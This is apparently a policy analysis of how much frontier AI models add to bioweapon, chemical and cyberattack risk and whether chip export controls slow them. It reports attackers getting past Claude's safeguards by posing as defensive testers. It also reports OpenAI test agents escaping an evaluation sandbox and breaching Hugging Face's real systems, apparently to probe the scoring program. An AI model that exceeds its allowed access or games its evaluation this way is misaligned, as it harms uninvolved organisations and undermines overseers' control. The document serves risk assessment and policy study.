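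The trial could not test how well the difficulty of getting materials and equipment protects against an attack, because the organisers supplied both. The experts who spoke to the New York Times pointed out that anyone can buy synthetic DNA, hire outside laboratories for parts of the work and use a chatbot to help coordinate it. How hard that is depends partly on whether suppliers screen their customers. An attacker also has to avoid attention, so he cannot get much of the help that a student gets, but he may have far longer than eight weeks.

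Hands-on skill still looks like a real barrier, though a lower one than the trial's main result suggested. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security forecast that the next generation of models would significantly reduce the barriers to making weapons. That forecast now looks right for work done on a computer, but it remains plausible and unproven for laboratory work.

### What the developers have concluded

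OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry since July 2025. Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards that year. Each company could no longer rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background. That uncertainty is a reasonable basis for precautions, but it does not show that the models provide such help.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

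Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it applies the rating conservatively. The rating is often shortened to "CB-1 reached", which is more definite than Anthropic's position. The participants in the laboratory trial were close to the people CB-1 describes, and older models gave them no clear advantage in completing the work.

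The decision on CB-2 depends more on judgement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, misjudged how specific a plan needed to be and reassured users about real obstacles. It also made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The median rating among biologists was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time), and nobody gave it a 4.

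The margin may be narrowing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 called the company's CB-2 decision much less clear than before and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same decision for Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders of exercises with Mythos 5.2 estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, according to extracts in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

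Anthropic considers the remaining CB-1 risk low because it filters requests, limits access and guards the weights. Those protections have had gaps, including an eleven-month lapse reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who has checked

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Mythos 5.1 itself and alone decided what the results meant, though outside organizations do some of the testing. SecureBio helped write several of Anthropic's tests, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics grades others, and the Frontier Design Group ran one of the exercises with biologists.

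An outside test may cover only some of a model's risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before release, but only for whether it could speed up AI research, and did not try to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds (METR, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute as testers of Mythos 5.2, but does not specify which of them tested its biological capabilities.

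MCNAIR, a group that independently assessed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much the decision depends on labor-intensive evaluations. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed it, so outsiders can check the scores but cannot tell whether they support the conclusion.

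Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold during 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the year's policy changes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. At the least, the change makes this year's finding that the threshold was not met hard to compare with an earlier one.

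Governments have begun to do more of the work themselves. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write relevant laboratory protocols. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and the lab's tasks include making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more, so the companies could contribute twice as much as the state.

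### Chemical weapons

Developers usually give one rating for chemical and biological weapons together, and most of the evidence behind it is biological. Every automated test in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 concerns viruses or genetic sequences. The chemical evidence comes from red-teaming, in which two chemists thought the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a score of 0. With so few raters and such sharp disagreement, the results support almost no conclusion about chemistry, and findings about virology may not carry over.

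The most famous chemical result is from 2022, when researchers at a drug-discovery company reversed the goal of an AI system they used to screen out toxic compounds. It designed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), but the researchers made none of them. The system was also small and specialised, so the study is a weak argument for restricting the large clusters that train frontier models.

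A shortage of designs was probably never the main obstacle to chemical attacks. Chemists have known of highly toxic substances for generations. Anyone who wants to use one as a weapon has to obtain ingredients that governments monitor under the Chemical Weapons Convention, make the substance without poisoning himself, and spread it effectively. Unlike a contagious disease, a chemical does not multiply after release, so a larger attack needs a larger supply.

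Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant. The attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands. A private group could therefore make a chemical weapon long before AI, but doing so took resources few groups have. An AI model might replace some of the chemists' knowledge. It would help much less with building a plant or obtaining supplies, and nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial that measures how much difference a model makes.

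### Novices and state programmes

The evidence of uplift is better for people with some expertise than for people with none, who are the concern of most public warnings, including the official ones behind the 2024 chip rules. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly says that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions.

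An exercise by the Frontier Design Group gave biologists with doctorates a defensive problem in agriculture and paired them with people skilled at using AI. Two teams included specialists in the subject, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. The exercise involved only five teams and produced only written plans. It shows that AI can narrow a gap in expertise at the planning stage, but not whether the plans would work.

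More uplift from AI does not always mean more risk. A government with an established weapons programme already employs specialists, so AI mainly saves them time. Whether that government uses a weapon depends much more on the threat of retaliation and the danger to its own people than on AI's help. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that defenders may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state.

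AI could make a bigger difference to governments and rich groups between these extremes, which can hire competent biologists but not the few people who could design a new weapon. CB-2 describes this gap, and Anthropic believes its models do not yet fill it.

Some skilled users may already be seeking AI's help with biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases, one of which involved a user from a military research institute. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to establish, because work on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods. The cases do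 not show how much Claude would have helped.

After Claude refused his request, the researcher at the military institute tried to reach less restricted versions of the model through connections that hid his location. Compute controls would affect someone like him only if American companies kept him out and his next choice was a model that his own country had to train.

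## How much AI adds to cyberattack risk

Hackers can carry out an attack entirely on computers, so they don't need anything closely comparable to the hands-on laboratory skills that amateur biologists lack. Researchers can also test AI models on tasks much closer to real attacks than is possible in biology, and since 2025 they have had real AI-assisted attacks to study.

### How researchers measure hacking ability

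Most attacks begin with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how someone has set it up. The attacker then needs an exploit, meaning code or a series of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. Capture-the-flag tasks test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws one at a time. The tester hides a piece of text in a deliberately weakened system, and the model passes if it finds the text. Before April 2025, no model could complete expert-level tasks of this kind. A year later, Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

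Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real products. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent ones, all in a single component of a web browser. The most serious result a model can achieve is to run code of its choosing on the target. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a joint British and American assessment in July, the most capable closed models did this for about 20 of the 41. But an intruder who gets into one machine still has to find a way through the rest of the network.

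Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test how far an AI model can get through a cyberattack. AISI's first, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers record how often a model finishes all the steps and how many it completes on average.

Finishing all 32 steps is much harder than doing well at most of them. Suppose a model had the same chance of success at each step and could not retry. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time. At 96.3 per cent it would finish 30 per cent of the time, and at 98.4 per cent it would finish 60 per cent of the time. Real models can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but this example illustrates how a modest improvement at each step can turn a model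 that almost never finishes into one that usually does.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on the model's success rates across a separate set of tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was 16 minutes, assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, which means the results understate what newer models can do.

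### The results in 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

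AISI did not know whether those two models marked a new, faster trend, and it could no longer use its tasks to find out, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The earlier estimate is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

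The simulated networks gave testers more room. As late as March 2026 no publicly available model had finished an attack on one. The best got through more than half the steps, nearly six times as many as its counterpart eighteen months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski take these figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security. AISI has since published these results:

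| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Did not finish |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 3 of 10 |
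| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts per version, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance. By a standard test for small samples, two equally capable versions of Mythos Preview would differ by at least that much about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, is better evidence that it had improved.

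The first two networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore drew a limited conclusion from the April test, that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it network access.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which it meant as a much harder cybersecurity test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but both models did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run cost about $50.

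Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection but lacked the latest security updates, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models can do after getting inside, but it is weak evidence about whether they could get in and no evidence that they could evade a competent security team.

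Other features made the test harder than many real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many working company networks. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. AISI regards its results as a minimum because a larger budget or a skilled human guiding the model might improve them.

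AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. That omission would be serious in biology, but it matters less here because if a model can do a large part of the attack alone, a user with little skill gains nearly all of that ability for the price of running it. The main obstacles are those AISI removed for the test or did not include. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's reminder that real attackers would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, find a way in, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

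OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026, the first of its models to reach the highest level on its scale. Its 2025 framework reserves that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, presents the British result as support for that rating of both Astra models. The result supports the rating, at least for the part about hardened targets, but doesn't prove it, because the test was a simulation without human defenders.

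### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it called GTG-1002, which it disclosed two months later. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into several of them, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

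The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by persuading it that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Axios called the attack fully automated, which goes beyond that estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the group's other tools were mostly simple and freely available, and that people had to check Claude's findings because it sometimes exaggerated them or made them up. The case is good evidence that AI let a small team attack many targets at once, but poor evidence that it let the team do anything new, because state hackers were breaking into banks and government agencies long before. Anthropic based the attribution and the percentage on its own records, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

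The hackers reached Claude through ordinary access to a commercial product, and the processors that ran it belonged to Anthropic or its suppliers. Restricting chip exports to China does nothing to prevent such access, and even the Diffusion Rule left it open. Checking who opens an account, watching for suspicious use and training the model to refuse are more direct protections against this kind of attack. In this case, the attackers got access and fooled the model, but monitoring eventually worked.

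Supporters of the controls could instead argue that the controls helped keep state hackers on a service where Anthropic could catch them. A Chinese intelligence service would presumably prefer a model that no American company could observe, yet this group used Claude, perhaps because Chinese models were not good enough in 2025. The controls may have helped keep those models behind. The argument is reasonable, but the case is not enough to establish that a lack of chips led the group to use Claude. The group may have found Claude Code convenient or wanted to disguise where the attack came from.

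The benefit would also be temporary. A government short of chips can still give its hackers priority access to them or let the hackers use an open-weight model. The NCSC expects open-weight models comparable with Astra on cyber tasks to appear during 2027. Attackers can run such models themselves, so once one is good enough for their purposes, no foreign company can see them planning an attack or close their account.

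### Test agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an evaluation's test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability and believed the environment was isolated. Along the way, the models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

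Other organisations had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and Meta reported a case in August. AISI also acknowledged that its test agents had taken sustained action against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They think the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the company failed to enforce any limits. They also think much of the near-term danger depends on how people contain and use models, which any organisation can improve without owning a frontier model.

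Who was at fault for the breach hardly matters when judging AI's capability. Nobody had prepared Hugging Face's systems as a test, so the usual objection that success in a simulation may not carry over to real targets does not apply. The breach does not show what an ordinary criminal could achieve, since OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and a large laboratory's computing power. Export controls could not have prevented it, because the chips and the models were both American.

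### What criminals have done

In May 2026 Google said a well-known criminal group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool and to write an exploit for it. Claims Journal's *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations* (2026) describes it as the first such case Google had identified. The group planned a mass attack but did not carry it out. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of September, Google had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

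Two months later, Google's investigators found an exposed server running AI agents that could carry out at least part of an attack without human help. The agents watched for security updates to popular web software, worked out which flaw an update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the code were in Russian and the targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google did not name a group or a state.

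Accounts of this discovery differ on how autonomous the attack was. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. But the Google statement he quotes covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and a person still had to build the system and choose its purpose. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in another three to six months. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its own defensive products.

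Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers had been using one freely available AI framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Google found criminals and suspected Chinese spies experimenting with such tools.

None of these attackers needs a data centre. The agents on the exposed server used both frontier models and models running on local machines. Other criminals steal access to commercial models and resell it for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $7 to $1,800 at those prices. Buyers may not find a model that strong, or one without safeguards, but a shortage of computing power will not stop them.

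AI's effect on the total amount of hacking is harder to measure. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI is a plausible reason for the rise, but the count does not show how attackers found each flaw, and investigators may also have become better at noticing them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. The British attack, on the Department for Work and Pensions, took some online services down for days. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran most of the attack or that it wrote a convincing email, so these cases are weak evidence of AI's effect until investigators publish more.

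### Attackers and defenders

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A software company that finds such a flaw first can fix it, and the fix protects every customer who installs it. The company can search its own code openly, with as much computing power as it can afford, whereas an intruder has to work on someone else's systems without being noticed. Over several years, these advantages could make widely used software much safer.

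The difficulty is the time it takes to fix a flaw everywhere once it is found. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be AI finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Attackers can also use an update to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a hospital takes ten days to install updates. If attackers need fourteen days to turn a new update into an exploit, the hospital is safe from that exploit. If an AI system needs one day, the hospital is exposed for nine. Finding the flaw sooner would not shorten that exposure unless the hospital also installed the update sooner, which is why the NCSC now wants organisations to fix serious flaws within hours. Some old equipment cannot be updated at all.

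AI-run attacks have weaknesses. Current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that defenders can recognise. They also produce a lot of useless output. After two flaws in a common web language became public in October, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online. These still helped attackers a little, because security staff had to check each one.

Weak basic security still explains most successful intrusions. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers are mostly pursuing "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations with sound security. They wrote before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The models in that test began inside the network, so the results do not refute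 this claim about gaining access, but they make it unsafe to assume that good internal security will stop an intruder who gets in.

Defenders can therefore reduce much of this danger, using measures that Haigh admits are not new. This makes a delay from chip controls valuable, because defenders already know what to do with the time. But organisations that have ignored the same advice for years may not act on it during a delay of a few months.

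For now, attackers probably have the advantage against badly maintained systems, but it is unclear who has it against well-defended ones. Chip controls could reduce the risk of cyberattack if they slowed attackers more than defenders. They could also increase it, because hospitals, banks and software companies in restricted countries need capable models to protect themselves, and the flaws they fail to find may be in products that people use worldwide.

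### How the evidence compares with biology and chemistry

The evidence that AI adds to the danger is clearly stronger for hacking than for biological or chemical weapons. A model that takes control of a simulated network has done the same kind of work that a real attack requires. A virology examination tests only knowledge, and the one large laboratory trial found no clear advantage from AI in completing the work. The cyber evidence also includes breaches of real companies, whereas the cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed involved requests it had blocked. For chemistry, there is little evidence beyond the opinions of three chemists who disagreed.

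The evidence on how much AI helps people is better for biology than for cyber, because the laboratory trial had a comparison group and the cyber studies described here did not. Nobody knows how many more organisations the GTG-1002 team reached than it would have without Claude. How much AI adds is therefore uncertain for a state with many skilled hackers, but less so for amateurs, because few of them could get through Zero Energy without help.

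The possible harm differs too. Published accounts of these attacks describe stolen data, fraud and services out of action. Stolen data does not spread from person to person as an engineered disease might. An attack on a power grid or a hospital system could kill people, and the later Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but that simulation had no defenders, so it does not show how likely such an attack is. The firmer cyber evidence mainly concerns crime, spying and disruption, so officials who justify the chip controls by the worst imaginable attack have to rely mostly on the weaker biological evidence.

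## How far training compute determines these capabilities

Chip controls can reduce these dangers only if dangerous capabilities depend on computing power. Developers have repeatedly made better models by using more of it, but each year they also find ways to reach any given level of capability with less. The controls therefore delay developers with few chips only until training a capable model takes no more computing power than they have.

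### Why compute looks like the best lever

A developer needs chips, data, methods and skilled staff to build a frontier model. Governments struggle to restrict data and methods because people can copy them, and skilled staff can move abroad. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and makers can refuse to sell. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. By his figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, a purchase that is hard to hide.

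The case for export controls also depends on compute producing capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. It adds that scaling laws, the equations relating compute to performance, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. But the correlation probably exaggerates the effect of compute, because developers were improving their methods while they were buying more chips, and a newer model usually benefits from both.

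Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then compared models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same data and methods. They modelled the relationship as

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Their average value for k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Compute clearly matters, but each further gain of that size costs ten times as much as the last.

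Ho and colleagues also estimate that the best models gain 0.55 points a year, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year without any new chips. These estimates are rough because the value of k comes from three families of four models each, all of which Meta has since replaced.

### The comparison with enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are hard to make, and that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They propose inspection visits, tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, and licences that record where each chip is.

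The comparison with uranium holds up well for manufacturing, and chip production may even be easier to control. Pakistan and North Korea learned to enrich uranium, but neither can make an advanced AI chip. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

AI chips are harder to keep count of than weapons-grade uranium. Almost any private purchase of the uranium is suspicious because hardly any business needs it, but companies buy AI chips in huge numbers for ordinary work. The same H200 can run a shopping assistant or help train a frontier model. Smuggled chips may also leave no records for investigators to follow.

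The compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year, whereas better engineering can reduce the fissile material needed for a bomb only to a minimum set by physics. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the compute requirement falls threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to detect models of the same capability.

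The most serious difference between uranium and training compute is that every bomb needs its own uranium, while a trained model can be copied any number of times without more training compute. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a cluster of a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

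Hendrycks and colleagues apply the comparison mainly to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage. American rules mainly target China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. Terrorists do not train frontier models, so the comparison works best for a small hostile state that wants its own large cluster. Besides controls on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues want better protection for model weights and stronger safeguards on the models.

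### Compute thresholds

Governments have set regulatory thresholds that use training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule used the same threshold for its control on model weights. At realistic speeds, 40,000 H200s would take about a week to reach the EU threshold.

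These thresholds are meant to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, not to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. They can be applied early, because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts but can test the model only afterwards. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a way to halt large training runs, add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

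Critics object that a threshold measures the size of a training run, which is at best a rough guide to what the model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ a good deal in hacking skill. Barnett explains that a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters and everything below the line is harmless, but better methods undermine both conditions.

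Regulators can lower a compute threshold as methods improve. The AI Act lets the European Commission do so without full parliamentary approval, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a developer reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless models and smaller companies. Thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, but a poor basis for deciding how many chips a country may safely have, which is roughly how BIS used them in the Diffusion Rule.

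### Algorithmic efficiency

The yearly efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is 3, a capability that takes 9 units of compute today will take 3 next year and 1 the year after. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it comes from better data.

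As training methods improve, reaching a given level of AI capability takes less compute each year. The standard estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A 2025 study by Ho, Denain and others puts the factor at 6, and Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10.

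MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses how quickly later developers can match a capability level that somebody has already reached, which is the question most relevant to export controls. Later developers know the level is achievable, and they can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' outputs. The analysis tracked the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each of several capability levels. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of nearly 60, but MIRI forecast a factor of 20 for the following year.

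The method is fragile because some trend lines ran through only two or three models, which made the estimated gain range from about 2× to almost 30,000× a year depending on the capability level. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader blamed the high average on two models that used compute wastefully. A rerun without them lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×, so the median seems safer to use. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks.

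The same discussion gives an example of a threshold going out of date. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the European threshold and under a twenty-fifth of the American one. Yet it was in the highest capability group, where only one other model had a usable compute estimate.

Other evidence suggests that developers with few chips gain less from better algorithms than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without important inventions of the past decade. Most gave a modest gain that did not vary with model size, and together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The largest gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and it grew with the amount of compute.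 On Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

If that pattern continues at larger sizes, efficiency gains mostly benefit whoever already has the most chips, and export controls are stronger than a simple average suggests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports the idea that some advances help only at large scale. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, so the pattern is unproven for models near frontier size.

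### How long a hundredfold shortage lasts

Suppose a leading developer reaches some dangerous capability with F operations, and a follower can afford only F/100. After t years the same capability costs F/g^t. The follower can afford it when g^t equals 100, which gives

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

| Estimate | g | Years to catch up | Range given for g | Years across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 team, as Epoch AI reports it | 3 | 4.2 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 to 11.4 |
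| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.6 | 1 to 50 | 1.2 to never |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2.0 | 2 to 50 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MIRI's median | 16 | 1.7 | none given | |
| MIRI's forecast | 20 | 1.5 | 2 to 200 | 0.9 to 6.6 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI and MIRI give 80 per cent intervals and Ho et al. (2024) give a 95 per cent interval, but the central estimates all fall between one and a half and just over four years. A value between 6 and 16 seems more realistic than 3 for a skilled follower today, because 3 excludes what developers have learned about the later stages of training. At those values, a hundredfold shortage of compute delays the follower by roughly two years.

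At sixfold annual growth (g = 6), cutting a rival's compute to a tenth delays it by 1.3 years, while halving its compute delays it by under five months. Each further tenfold cut adds only another 1.3 years, although it is presumably much harder to enforce.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes the follower's compute stays fixed, but a follower may buy, make or rent more chips each year. If its compute doubles annually, the wait falls from 2.6 years to 1.9 at g = 6, and from 4.2 years to 2.6 at g = 3.

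It also assumes that the follower gets every efficiency gain at once. But leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and a developer that wants to invent its own needs spare chips for experiments. The wait is longer still if efficiency gains are smaller at small scale. Epoch AI used the results of Gundlach and colleagues to calculate a yearly gain of about 2.2-fold at 10^23 operations. That would extend the wait to 5.7 years, though Epoch AI warns that the figure is not directly comparable with the others.

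Finally, t is the time to reach a fixed level of capability, and the leader will have advanced further by then. That helps a government trying to keep a lead, but not one trying to delay a dangerous model.

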